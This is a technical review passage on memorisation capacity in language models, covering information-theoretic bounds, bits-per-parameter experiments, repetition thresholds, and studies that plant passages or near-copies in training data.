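A memory that wrongly accepts 1% of non-facts would still accept 10 billion falsehoods if it stored a million facts among a trillion plausible statements. Reducing those errors to a million would take about 20 bits per fact, and no fixed number of bits per fact would eliminate them all as the number of plausible statements grows. Letting the memory reject some facts reduces the storage needed only a little. A memory that misses 10% of the facts and wrongly accepts 1% of the non-facts still needs 5.5 bits per fact.

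Guo and Li proved that when log loss measures the errors, a model with too little memory does best by giving every fact the same high score and each non-fact either that score or zero. Neither forgetting some facts nor giving uncertain statements middling scores is optimal. With b bits of memory per fact, the share of non-facts that get the high score is 2⁻ᵇ.

Log loss heavily penalizes forgetting facts. A true statement with a score of 0.01 adds 6.6 bits of loss, and one with a score of zero adds infinite loss. Middling scores for non-facts also add avoidable loss. If no fact ever scores 0.5, for example, any statement with that score must be false, so lowering its score to zero reduces the loss without using more memory. The only errors left are non-facts that the stored information can't distinguish from facts. A stricter cut-off can't remove these errors without also rejecting those facts.

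Guo and Li trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to recognise 15,145 random 15-letter strings, which served as the facts. The networks had two layers and between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. Some non-facts scored as high as the facts. The divergence between the two groups' score distributions was about 12% above the minimum for the losses the networks reached. However, when the training loss put little weight on facts, both sets of scores spread out instead of gathering at the predicted values.

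They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, to recognise 10,000 identification numbers or book numbers (ISBNs). They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter, whose rank determines how many trainable parameters it has. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14 to 22% above the minimum. These comparisons take the achieved losses as given, so they support the predicted trade-off between errors and memory but don't show that training used all the available memory. The adapters held 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, compared with about 2 in the small transformers.

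### Partial recall of many facts

A model may recognise a question and still have stored too little to answer it. Wang and colleagues separate the errors that come from poor storage from those that come from never having seen the fact. There are N possible questions, each with K equally likely answers, and the learner has seen the answers to M of them. It has B bits of memory. Its overall error rate E satisfies

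E ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

In the first term, δ(r) is the lowest possible error when the memory has r bits per fact. It is the inverse of the previous section's rate-distortion function for right-or-wrong scoring. The second term is the error from guessing on questions the learner has never seen.

The proof uses the fact that a memory of B bits can carry at most B bits of information about the M answers, so the learner's reconstructions can't carry more than that either. Rate-distortion theory then gives the lowest error possible at B/M bits per answer. If each answer has ten possible values, allowing 10% of the answers to be wrong lowers the memory needed from 3.32 bits per answer to about 2.54.

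When a learner has to spread a fixed memory over more facts, the lowest possible error on the facts it has seen rises, while the lowest possible error over all facts falls. Suppose there are 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and the learner has 160 bits of memory. After it has seen 50 facts, the lowest possible error is 1.1% on those facts and 89.1% overall. After it has seen all 5,000, the two errors are the same, at 83.1%, because no facts remain unseen.

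A learner that can choose what to store can keep old facts by ignoring new ones. Once its memory is full, the number of facts it knows should stay constant.

Wang and colleagues tested real models by teaching them random digits for invented names. They trained adapters of three ranks on Qwen3-8B, with ten passes through the facts in each run, then asked about the same facts in a new form. Guessing gives an error rate of 90%. The numbers in brackets, calculated for this report, show how many facts a model would have to know to reach each score if it guessed the rest.

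| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% (480) | 3.2% (490) | 2.1% (500) |
| 2,048 | 11.8% (1,780) | 4.7% (1,940) | 3.0% (1,980) |
| 8,192 | 70.4% (1,780) | 38.2% (4,710) | 10.5% (7,240) |
| 28,672 | 88.4% (510) | 86.2% (1,210) | 71.2% (5,990) |

Higher-rank adapters store more facts, as the theory predicts. At rank 4, the number of known facts levels off between 2,048 and 8,192 facts taught, which looks like selective storage, but then falls by more than two thirds as more are taught. The number falls similarly at rank 16, while the drop at rank 64 is small compared with the variation between runs. Each fact was repeated as often in the largest set as in the smallest, so fewer exposures can't explain the loss. The adapters apparently did not keep facts they had room for. This is evidence against treating gradient descent as an optimal encoder, at least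 for adapters trained on many equally frequent facts.

The error rate depended more on the amount of independent information than on the number of questions. In another experiment, the error rate was 44.7% for 8,192 questions with unrelated answers, but 9.1% for the same number of questions when 820 underlying facts determined the answers.

### The order in which models acquire knowledge

Some facts appear in real text far more often than others. Pan and colleagues, whose work on the Kolmogorov structure function came up in the previous section, model text as a combination of syntax, which has a fixed number of parameters, and knowledge, which grows with the data. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common item of knowledge is proportional to i^(−1/α), for some α between 0 and 1.

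With N training sentences, the average extra code length that comes from not yet knowing the source has an upper bound with two terms. Up to logarithmic factors, the term due to syntax shrinks as 1/N and the term due to knowledge as 1/N^(1 − α). Estimates of 1/α for FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, range from 1.35 to 1.5. At 1.5, a thousand times more data reduces the syntax term a thousandfold and the knowledge term only tenfold. In the accompanying experiments, the loss first fell for facts of every frequency, as the model learned the shared sentence patterns. After that it fell for common facts before rare ones.

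A second theorem limits the model's capacity to C bits. If item k has frequency pₖ and receives mₖ bits, the best allocation solves

minimise the sum of pₖ × aₖ × bₖ^(−mₖ), keeping the sum of mₖ at or below C

where aₖ and bₖ are constants for each item. As with squared error in the previous section, this trade-off is curved, so the best allocation gives nothing to items below a certain frequency and stores many of those above it only in part.

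Experiments on invented biographies showed such a cut-off. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently failed on facts that occurred fewer than 508 times in the data, however many passes it made through them. More passes expose the model to every fact more often but leave each fact's share of the data unchanged, so competition between facts for space in the model explains this result better than a fixed number of exposures needed to learn each fact. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu showed a similar pattern on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, where larger models could answer questions about rarer facts.

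When all the facts were equally common, the loss stayed nearly flat until the model reached a critical size, then dropped sharply. Gu and colleagues' theorem instead predicts that the loss falls in a straight line as capacity grows. A straight-line fall can also look flat and then steep if each model is several times larger than the last, because most of the added capacity then comes in the final steps. Even so, the experiment does not clearly support the prediction.

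### Compression in activations

Conklin and colleagues base their finding that activations approach optimal compression on the information bottleneck, a version of rate-distortion theory in which a representation should keep only what helps with a prediction. For an input X, a representation Z and a target Y, the best representation minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

where β sets how much the prediction is worth. Here X is the text so far, Y is the text that follows, and Z is the model's activations.

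During the training of OLMo 2 7B, the activations (Z) first gained information about the following text (Y). They then slowly lost information about the input (X) and moved towards the theoretical limit. The 1B version went through the first phase but then drifted away from the limit. Across 47 open models, the ratio I(Y; Z)/I(X; Z) had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks.

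The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much of the text in the prompt survives in the activations, so it is little help in identifying which passages the weights store. Memorised text is training text that the model has to supply from its weights because it is no longer in front of the model. A model could discard irrelevant details of its input very efficiently whether it had memorised a thousand poems or none.

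The estimation method makes the measure even less sensitive to single passages. Conklin and colleagues average over 10,000 samples of web text and group the activations by the most recent one to four tokens, because longer sequences recur too rarely to give reliable estimates. The opening of a memorised passage is usually much longer than four tokens, and the passage may not occur in the sample at all, so learning one more 150-bit continuation would barely change the estimate.

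### From random facts to running prose

The theorems on recall assume facts that are short, independent and impossible to guess. Prose differs from such facts in ways that affect how many bits it takes to store. Recognition takes 6.6 bits, twice as many as a ten-way answer, but would add only about 4% to a 150-bit continuation. It would be needed only once, because each token the model produces becomes part of the cue for the next.

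Errors matter much more when a model has to reproduce a passage than when it answers separate quiz questions. For facts with ten possible answers, accepting a 10% error rate saves almost a quarter of the storage, which is a good tradeoff in a quiz. But a model that made independent errors on 10% of tokens would get a 50-token passage entirely right only 0.5% of the time.

Brown and colleagues' next-bit task is closer to text, since the learner has to continue a sequence. But each bit in its strings is a coin flip, whereas a reader can guess much of an English sentence from its context. Their proofs also assume that subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for natural language. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption.

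Also, a fact often appears far more times in the training text than any one sentence that states it. The cut-off of 508 in Pan and colleagues' experiment therefore applies to facts, and a model could store every fact above it without keeping any sentence verbatim.

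## Experiments that measure storage capacity

Prediction 1 was that the number of bits a model stores about particular passages levels off at a limit that grows with its number of parameters. This is hard to test on ordinary text, because a model can lower its log loss on a sentence by learning English as well as by storing the sentence. Most capacity experiments therefore use random data. A random string contains no general patterns to learn, so a model can lower its log loss on the string only by storing information about it.

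### Random strings

Morris and colleagues made training sets out of 64-token strings, picking each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704, and knowing one string is no help with another. A model that has stored nothing about a string needs 704 bits on average to encode it. The measure of unintended memorisation then needs no reference model:

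bits stored = 704 − code length under the trained model

"How much do language models memorize?" (Morris et al., 2025) reports experiments on models built like OpenAI's GPT-2, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each model was trained for a million steps on a set of strings, and the size of the set varied between runs. When the set was small, the total stored matched the information in the data, so the model had memorized every string. Larger sets raised the total up to a point, after which it stayed roughly level. That level was proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

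At that rate, a model with 20 million parameters can hold about 72 million bits, or 100,000 strings. Each training step covered 2,048 strings, so a model trained on that many strings processed each one about 20,000 times.

Each weight in these models was a 16-bit number. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average capacity only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits evidently do not add storage capacity. The version of the paper published in 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.

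### Web text beyond the ceiling

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They cut the pages into 64-token texts and removed all duplicates, so each text appeared once in the dataset. Here they needed the larger reference model described in the first section to stand in for general knowledge.

Once the data exceeded the model's capacity, unintended memorisation of individual texts fell and the loss on unseen text began to improve. The allocation rule explains why the two go together. A model can store each text outright while everything fits, but when space runs out, patterns shared by thousands of texts take priority over the wording of any one text. The room left for particular passages, C in the earlier calculation, therefore shrinks as the training text grows. Part of the measured fall, though, comes from the scoring method, which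 records zero memorisation for a text whenever the larger reference model predicts it better, even if the smaller model has stored something about it.

Extraction also fell as the training sets grew. Given 32-token prefixes, the models reproduced every text in the smallest sets, but the rate dropped with larger sets until it almost equalled the rate for 10,000 texts the models had never seen. By this matched comparison, the remaining extraction was all due to predictable text.

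The allocation rule does not predict a single outcome here, because it lets tied passages share the bits in any way. If the models had kept a few passages whole, they would have shown an excess over unseen text. They did not, so either training spread the bits thinly across the passages or general knowledge had taken up nearly all the capacity.

Morris and colleagues used the same runs to derive a law for membership inference, which means guessing from a model's loss whether a given text was in its training data. They scored the guesses by F1, which penalizes both missed texts and false alarms and is about 0.5 here for random guessing. The score follows an S-shaped curve in the ratio of the model's capacity to the number of training texts, staying close to 1 when capacity is ample and falling to 0.5 as the number of texts grows.

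The law was tested on models of about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on datasets sized so that the predicted scores were 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The measured scores were close to the predictions at 0.55 and 0.95 and furthest off at 0.75, where the curve is steepest. By this law, a model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter should give no usable signal about an average text, and current models are trained on far more than that. The law comes from deduplicated data and does not cover passages with many copies.

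Some texts were exceptions to the general decline. Morris and colleagues compared each text's unintended memorisation with a standard score for how rare its words are in the rest of the data, and found that texts with higher scores tended to be memorised more. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised texts contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, in a collection that is almost entirely English. The model could reproduce the text with the rarest words, a Japanese sequence, from a single token, even though it was one of about 260,000 texts in the training set.

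This only loosely fits prediction 3, under which log loss gives surprising text a slight advantage. A text full of rare words has more residual bits, so it can rank highest in bits without being more completely stored. The Japanese text, however, is stored completely. Its opening token occurs almost nowhere else, so recognising the text takes very few bits. The weights tied to such a token are also used for few other texts, so later training on English may change them little. This protection from later training would not help an encoder that could use any bit of storage for any passage.

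### Facts in place of strings

A year before that work, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with invented biographies. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. Together these six attributes carried 47.6 bits, not counting the name. A program wrote the biographies from 50 sentence templates per attribute, so the model was almost never trained on the same wording twice. They counted only the reduction in log loss on the names and facts, so they measured stored facts rather than verbatim memory.

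When each fact appeared 1,000 times, models of every shape reached about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, they reached 1 bit. Capacity was slightly lower when each person had one fixed biography instead, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to models wasting capacity on sentence structures. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 reduced capacity almost not at all, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Together with the small gain from 32-bit weights, this suggests that precision beyond about 8 bits adds little capacity.

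They also diluted the training data with junk, so that seven eighths of the tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, too many for any of them to recur often. The useful biographies still appeared 100 times each, but the model stored up to 20 times less information about them. This goes against prediction 4, because storing facts that appear 100 times reduces log loss far more per bit than storing facts that appear once or twice, so the model should have kept storing the repeated facts.

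Longer training recovered most of the loss. Compared with the junk-free run of 100 appearances, capacity with junk was lower by a factor of 3 after 300 appearances, 1.5 after 600 and 1.3 after 1,000. So the junk mainly slowed learning, although these runs don't show whether it also lowered the maximum capacity.

Two variations fit the theory better. When the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, it did no harm. All the facts about 1,000 people take up well under 100,000 bits, so storing them displaced little else. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of each useful biography, the 20-fold loss shrank to twofold. The token makes text worth storing easier to recognise. A web address at the top of a page could do the same in real training data.

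### Estimates from 2026

Later experiments changed what models had to memorise, how they were trained and how success was measured. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports one of the lower estimates, 0.785 bits per parameter. Song and Ye trained very small transformers, with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, to attach random labels to random four-token inputs. Each label had 115 possible values and so carried 6.8 bits. They used strong regularisation and stopped each run once its loss had not improved for 100 passes through the data, and both settings were unfavourable to storage.

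Song and Ye also timed how long models took to fit a set of random labels. The number of passes rose exponentially with f, the share of the estimated capacity that the data would fill:

passes needed ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f)

That is about 37 passes at a tenth of capacity and 3,100 at half. They did not observe fits much beyond half, but the trend suggests that a model approaches full capacity very slowly.

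In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) varied how often strings repeated within one training set. They generated 100,000 random strings of 100 bits and made the frequency of the k-th most common string proportional to 1/k. A string counted as memorised when the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. Capacity again grew in proportion to parameter count, at about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 bit for twelve-layer models.

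The models memorised the strings roughly in order of frequency, so the number of memorised strings directly measures the repetition threshold. At the twelve-layer rate, a model with a million parameters would hold the 10,000 most common strings, the last of which appears about 400 times in training. Doubling the parameters would raise the number of strings to 20,000 and lower the threshold to about 200, which matches the halving that prediction 2 gives for this kind of distribution. However, models also learn frequent strings sooner, so frequency order alone doesn't prove that the strings compete for space.

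The same study contains evidence against prediction 6. Halfway through training, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones of the same frequencies. By the end, the old and new strings had appeared equally often, so an encoder that used only those counts would have treated them alike. But the one-layer models recalled the new strings well and had lost the old ones.

A different scaling seems at first to contradict the linear ceiling. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn N random facts without a single error. Width here is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. For 45 to 49,920 facts, the minimum width d followed

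d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

Doubling a large set of facts adds only about 2 to the minimum width. The paper argues that earlier studies missed this because they trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. When its own experiments tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the minimum width grew much faster, roughly as N^0.75 for N facts.

Basareh and colleagues gave every entity in the facts its own token, and each token has its own row of d weights. With 49,920 facts, the table of token rows has over 300,000 parameters, while the main body of the model has 4,617. The facts contain 700,000 bits, or about 2.2 bits per parameter when all parameters are counted. This figure stays between 2.04 and 2.19 for every set of 1,560 facts or more. Better training made the models far narrower, but the maximum number of bits per parameter was still close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found.

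*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applies the random-string method to LoRA adapters, the small trainable add-ons to a frozen model. A model with 2.2 million parameters stored 3.95 bits per parameter when all its weights were trained, close to the 32-bit result of Morris and colleagues. Adapters on the same model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. One of the larger adapters clearly levelled off, storing 620,000, 620,000 and 653,000 bits from training sets of 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 million bits.

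How much an adapter could store depended on its position as well as its size. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, one on the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while one on the attention layers stored 2.03.

The total did not always level off, either. A small adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, stored 2.22 bits per parameter from 3,200 strings and nothing measurable from 6,400. The adapters of Wang and colleagues in the previous section also lost facts when they had too many to learn. Tan and colleagues' measure exaggerates the collapse, because Qwen2.5-0.5B initially uses 1,068 bits to encode a 704-bit string, and the measure counts nothing as stored until the adapter has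 removed the excess. Even so, the adapter behaved very differently from an encoder that fills its capacity and ignores the remaining strings.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Material | What counted as stored | Appearances per item | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random 64-token strings | All log loss saved | About 20,000 at capacity in the largest models | 3.5–3.8 |
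| Tan and colleagues | Random 64-token strings | All log loss saved | Thousands or more on the small model | 3.95 for all weights, 2.0–3.4 for its LoRA adapters |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Only error-free recall of the whole set | Up to 40,000 | 2.0–2.2 for larger sets |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Log loss saved on names and facts | 1,000 or 100 | 2 or 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random 100-bit strings | 100 bits per string at 90% accuracy | About 40 to 4 million for twelve layers | 0.5–1 |
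| Song and Ye | Random labels | All log loss saved | Up to 5,000 | 0.8 |

The effect of training length is the easiest to isolate because two of the studies varied it while holding the task fixed. Allen-Zhu and Li measured twice the capacity when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training rather than 100. Tan and colleagues measured capacity repeatedly during the same runs, and their measurements at 16,000 steps were 14 to 34% lower than those at 256,000. The later measurements were still rising slowly.

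The success criterion can make a capacity estimate too high or too low. A 100-bit string recalled with 10% errors can take as few as 53 bits to store, according to the rate-distortion function for right-or-wrong scoring. Nguyen and colleagues credit the model with all 100 bits for such a string, but with none for a string recalled at 85% accuracy. Basareh and colleagues use a stricter criterion, under which the model fails if it gets even one of 49,920 answers wrong.

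The effect of differences in the task is harder to isolate. A model that recognises one of Morris and colleagues' strings can then recall nearly 704 bits. Song and Ye's models had to handle a new input for every 6.8 bits, which may use the weights less efficiently. But their models were also tiny and heavily regularised, and no experiment has changed these conditions one at a time.

The studies support a storage limit proportional to model size, but the number of bits per parameter remains uncertain by a factor of several. The figure of 3.6 comes from models that saw every string thousands of times. Most passages in a real training corpus appear only a handful of times, so a model is likely to store less about them than its capacity would allow.

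Tan and colleagues found that a model can fail to store data it has room for. They hid random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the training data of an adapter with room for millions of bits. After three passes, the adapter had stored an average of 4.5 bits of each number that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of each that appeared 4 times and 23.8 bits of each that appeared 16 times. Lack of space can't explain these differences, because the hidden numbers totaled under 1,000 bits and an optimal encoder would have stored them all in full.

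Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it generated a correct answer. The adapter stored none of the hidden numbers because it never generated one by chance, and so was never rewarded for one.

### How much of a corpus fits

Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter it can hold 3.6 billion bits. If the text has 3 residual bits per token, about the rate at which Llama 2 encoded Wikipedia, the corpus contains 3 trillion bits. The share that fits is

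3.6 × 10⁹ ÷ (3 × 10¹²) = 0.12%

That comes to 1.2 billion tokens, or about 9,000 novels of 130,000 tokens each. The share is 0.07% at 2 bits per parameter and 0.03% at 1 bit.

All of these figures overestimate how much text a model can store verbatim, because they reserve the whole model for that text. Such a model would have no capacity left for the general patterns of English, and without them its passages would take much more than 3 bits per token to store. The calculation also treats every token as new, whereas a model needs to store a repeated passage only once. If the 1.2 billion tokens of text it stores appear 100 times each, their copies make up 12% of the corpus. A test that picks passages at random from the training data could then find that far more than 0.12% of the text is memorised.

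### What random strings leave out

Passages of prose share structure, so each takes fewer bits to store than a random string of the same length. The 704 bits that hold 64 random tokens would hold about 235 tokens of prose at 3 bits each. Basareh and colleagues saw a similar reduction with facts that imply one another, such as sibling relations that hold in both directions. Their models needed less width for these than for the same number of unrelated facts.

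But the shared structure has to be stored as well, and it draws on the same budget. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed this competition in simple networks that learn many tasks at once. Each task consists of features, some of which matter more than others. They proved that a network with room for N features does best to keep the N with the highest utility:

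utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within it

A small network therefore keeps improving at common tasks before it learns even the basics of a rare one. If the same holds for text, finer points of grammar and common knowledge may use capacity that an estimate based on random strings would treat as available for memorizing passages.

The competition also affects what a model retains during training. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task from training and brought it back at intervals. Narrow networks learned part of the task each time and lost it when training on the common tasks resumed, while wide networks kept what they had learned and built on it the next time the task appeared. The researchers then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with new artificial tasks mixed in, and only the larger models learned the rare and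 complex tasks. These experiments didn't require models to reproduce anything word for word, so they don't measure how many bits general knowledge leaves for storing passages.

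## Experiments that plant passages in the training data

Text that appears hundreds of times in ordinary training data is often a licence, a famous quotation or a page template, so it differs from most prose in more than its repetition. Researchers can isolate the effect of repetition by choosing passages themselves, deciding at random how often each one appears, and training a model on the result. Such experiments test three of the predictions more directly than capacity measurements do: that models keep passages above a repetition threshold (prediction 2), that added text displaces a passage only if the added text is worth more per bit (prediction 4), and that the timing of exposure makes no difference (prediction 6).

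### Memory and the number of copies

Wei, Godbole and colleagues, in *Hubble* (2025), trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained one model on the plain web text and another on the same text with planted material, including passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, chat logs and questions from standard AI tests. They randomly chose whether each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some smaller sets used only a few of these levels. They removed web pages that matched the planted passages to keep the counts accurate. The items with zero copies serve as a control group, since they differ from the others only by chance.

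One test used 1,000-character passages from little-read books. It measured how often the largest model, trained on 500 billion tokens, gave a planted passage a lower loss than one that was not in its training data, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Copies | Planted passage has the lower loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% |
| 4 | 55.6% |
| 16 | 73.2% |
| 64 | 99.6% |
| 256 | 100% |

A passage that appeared once was almost as hard to predict as an unseen one, which matches prediction 5 for text below the threshold. Most of the change came between 4 and 64 copies. The score at 16 copies could mean that the model stored just under half of the passages completely and nothing of the rest, or that it stored a little of nearly all of them. Another result favours partial storage. Wei and colleagues could detect memorisation from the loss at lower copy counts than from exact reproduction.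 If the model stored passages whole or not at all, both signs should appear at the same count.

The 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than the smaller one to reach the same level of memorization, which matches prediction 2. The number of copies needed also depended on the material and the prompt. In the version trained on 100 billion tokens, an attacker who already had most of a planted biography could almost always recover the remaining details when the training data contained only 16 copies of it.

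Extraction of book text also rises gradually with the number of copies. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, planted book excerpts between 1 and 128 times in the training data of models with 3 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 tokens and counted the next 32 as extractable if the model assigned their exact wording a probability of at least 0.1%. With ordinary left-to-right training, the extraction rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies and then began to level off. Only about 1% of the 337,200 continuations were extractable, partly because most tests started in the middle of an excerpt, where extraction was much less likely than at the opening.

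A second model was trained on the same excerpts in a rearranged form. It learned to fill in a missing middle section from the text on both sides, and each copy of an excerpt was split at different points. This model yielded 2,230 extractable continuations, compared with 3,279 from the first, although it yielded slightly more for excerpts with 128 copies. An optimal encoder would store the wording once and use it for either task. The difference suggests that a model trained by gradient descent stores a passage partly as responses to particular prompts, so copies that prompt the model in different ways reinforce each other less.

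A single appearance in the training data is rarely enough for a model to memorize a passage verbatim. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) resumed the training of Pythia models from saved checkpoints and added 256-token passages that the models had not seen. With 128 training examples in each batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce an average of 12 tokens in a row at best after one appearance. Larger batches reduced memorization, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024.

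Huang, Yang and Potts also examined text that the same model had apparently memorised during its original training. About 94% of these sequences appeared at least once in every 5 million training examples. Of the rarer ones, 54% followed a template whose variable parts were usually already in the prompt, and 21% were slight variants of other text. The rest were patterns that a model can continue without having memorised them, such as a list of consecutive numbers. When a model seems to have memorised text it saw only once, the text may therefore have had more copies than were counted, or it may have been easy to predict.

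### A sharp threshold for facts

The closest thing to a direct test of a threshold measures whether models learn facts, rather than exact wording. Gu and colleagues, who treat training as a knapsack problem, mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each biography contained five facts, such as a birth date and an employer, and was worded differently each time it appeared. They then tested whether a model could complete a sentence with the right fact.

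A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, scored close to zero when the biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the training tokens. Its score began to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero at shares up to 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. When the mixture was fixed and model size varied, accuracy also stayed near zero up to some size and then rose quickly to over 60%.

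To test whether these models just needed more exposure, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long with the share fixed at 20%. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero. The model had enough capacity for the facts, since it learned most of them when the share was higher. As the share fell below 40%, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy grew much faster than the gaps between a biography's appearances.

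Their explanation compares what a bit of storage is worth in two uses. Suppose the loss on web text falls with the model's capacity M as

web loss = C + A × M^(−α)

where C, A and α are constants. This kind of power law fits real training runs well. One more bit of capacity for web text then lowers the web loss by αA/M^(α+1). The same bit used for a fact saves an amount equal to f, the fact's share of the training data. If the biographies make up a share r of the mixture, a fact is worth storing when

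f > (1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

This is the allocation rule from the second section, with facts competing against general knowledge of web text for the model's capacity. The threshold is a share of the data, so training longer on the same mixture doesn't help a fact cross it. A larger model has a lower threshold because it has already stored the most valuable web patterns, so its next bit of web knowledge is worth less.

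The formula also predicts how quickly the threshold frequency falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues gave 10,000 biographies widely different frequencies in the training data and, for models of several sizes, found the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to M^1.15, where M is the number of parameters. A separate measurement of the loss on web text gave α = 0.283, which predicts M^1.28. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the threshold by a factor of about 2.2, compared with a predicted 2.4.

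The theory also suggested that deleting some facts could help a model learn more of them. With all 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost none, even when biographies made up 30% of its training data. Keeping a random 56% of the biographies made each remaining one appear more often, and the model then answered about 40% of the questions on the full set. When 62.5% were kept, accuracy was nearly zero. Training on the full set had almost no effect because every biography appeared too rarely to reach the threshold for being learned.

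The threshold could come from a balance between learning and forgetting rather than from competition for space. Suppose each appearance of a fact strengthens the model's memory of it, and training on the text in between weakens that memory. If the gaps are long enough, the model forgets as much as it learns, even after 3,000 appearances. This would also make the threshold depend on the fact's share of the data. The close match between the two exponents favours the allocation account, but larger models also forget less, which could lower the threshold in a similar way as size increases.

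The threshold was probably sharp partly because the data was uniform. All the biographies in the main experiments had the same format and frequency, so they crossed the threshold together. Book passages vary in how predictable they are and how much wording they share with other text. If each passage has its own threshold, the average over thousands of them will rise gradually, as it did in the planting experiments with books. Gu and colleagues also expect mixed real-world data to make the transition more gradual.

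### What counts as a copy

Prediction 2 ranks passages by their number of appearances, but real documents often contain near-copies. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much a near-copy contributes. They trained existing models further on data containing planted 100-token passages and altered versions of each. They found how many exact copies would have made the original passage equally easy to recognise as training text. An altered version worth 0.5 has half the effect of an exact copy. The figures below are for GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters.

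| Alteration | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 0.13–0.34 |

Three other models gave similar results for replaced tokens. This supports the suggestion in the second section that shared wording should count even when the surrounding text differs. But simply counting shared tokens overestimates the effect. If ten tokens in each version are replaced, every original token still appears in about 90% of the versions, so the count gives 0.9 instead of 0.65. With half the tokens replaced, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.19. A token probably reinforces the memory less when the words before it have changed, because those words are part of the context the model uses to predict it.

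Preserving a passage's meaning added little to memorization. When Shilov and colleagues replaced ten tokens with plausible alternatives, each altered version contributed 0.65 times as much as an exact copy, compared with 0.54 for random replacements. Paraphrases contributed more when they shared more four-word sequences with the original, but even the best contributed less than a version in which 15 tokens had been turned into nonsense. The models were small, and meaning may matter more in larger ones.

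Near-copies are common even after developers remove duplicate documents. In SlimPajama, a deduplicated collection of 627 billion tokens, Shilov and colleagues selected 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each. They estimated that each sequence also had about 3,000 near-copies, with at most a tenth of the tokens edited. If each near-copy counts as at least 0.6 of an exact copy, each sequence has the equivalent of at least 2,800 exact copies. An estimate of the repetition threshold that counts only exact copies could therefore be too low by a factor of nearly three.

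### The same copies in a larger corpus

The Hubble experiment measured the effect of dilution by training an 8-billion-parameter model on corpora of two sizes. Both corpora contained the same planted items, repeated the same number of times, but the larger one had five times as much other text. With the larger corpus, memorisation increased more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on a passage's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend dilution as a way to protect sensitive text.

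On a simple reading, this contradicts prediction 4. Memorizing a passage with 64 copies reduces total log loss by the same amount in either corpus, and the extra 400 billion tokens should contain few passages with more than 64 copies, because they came from a collection of web pages without duplicates. The model also had enough capacity for the planted text, which contained roughly 4 million tokens of distinct material. At 3 bits per token, that is about 12 million bits, while a model of this size can store about 30 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter.

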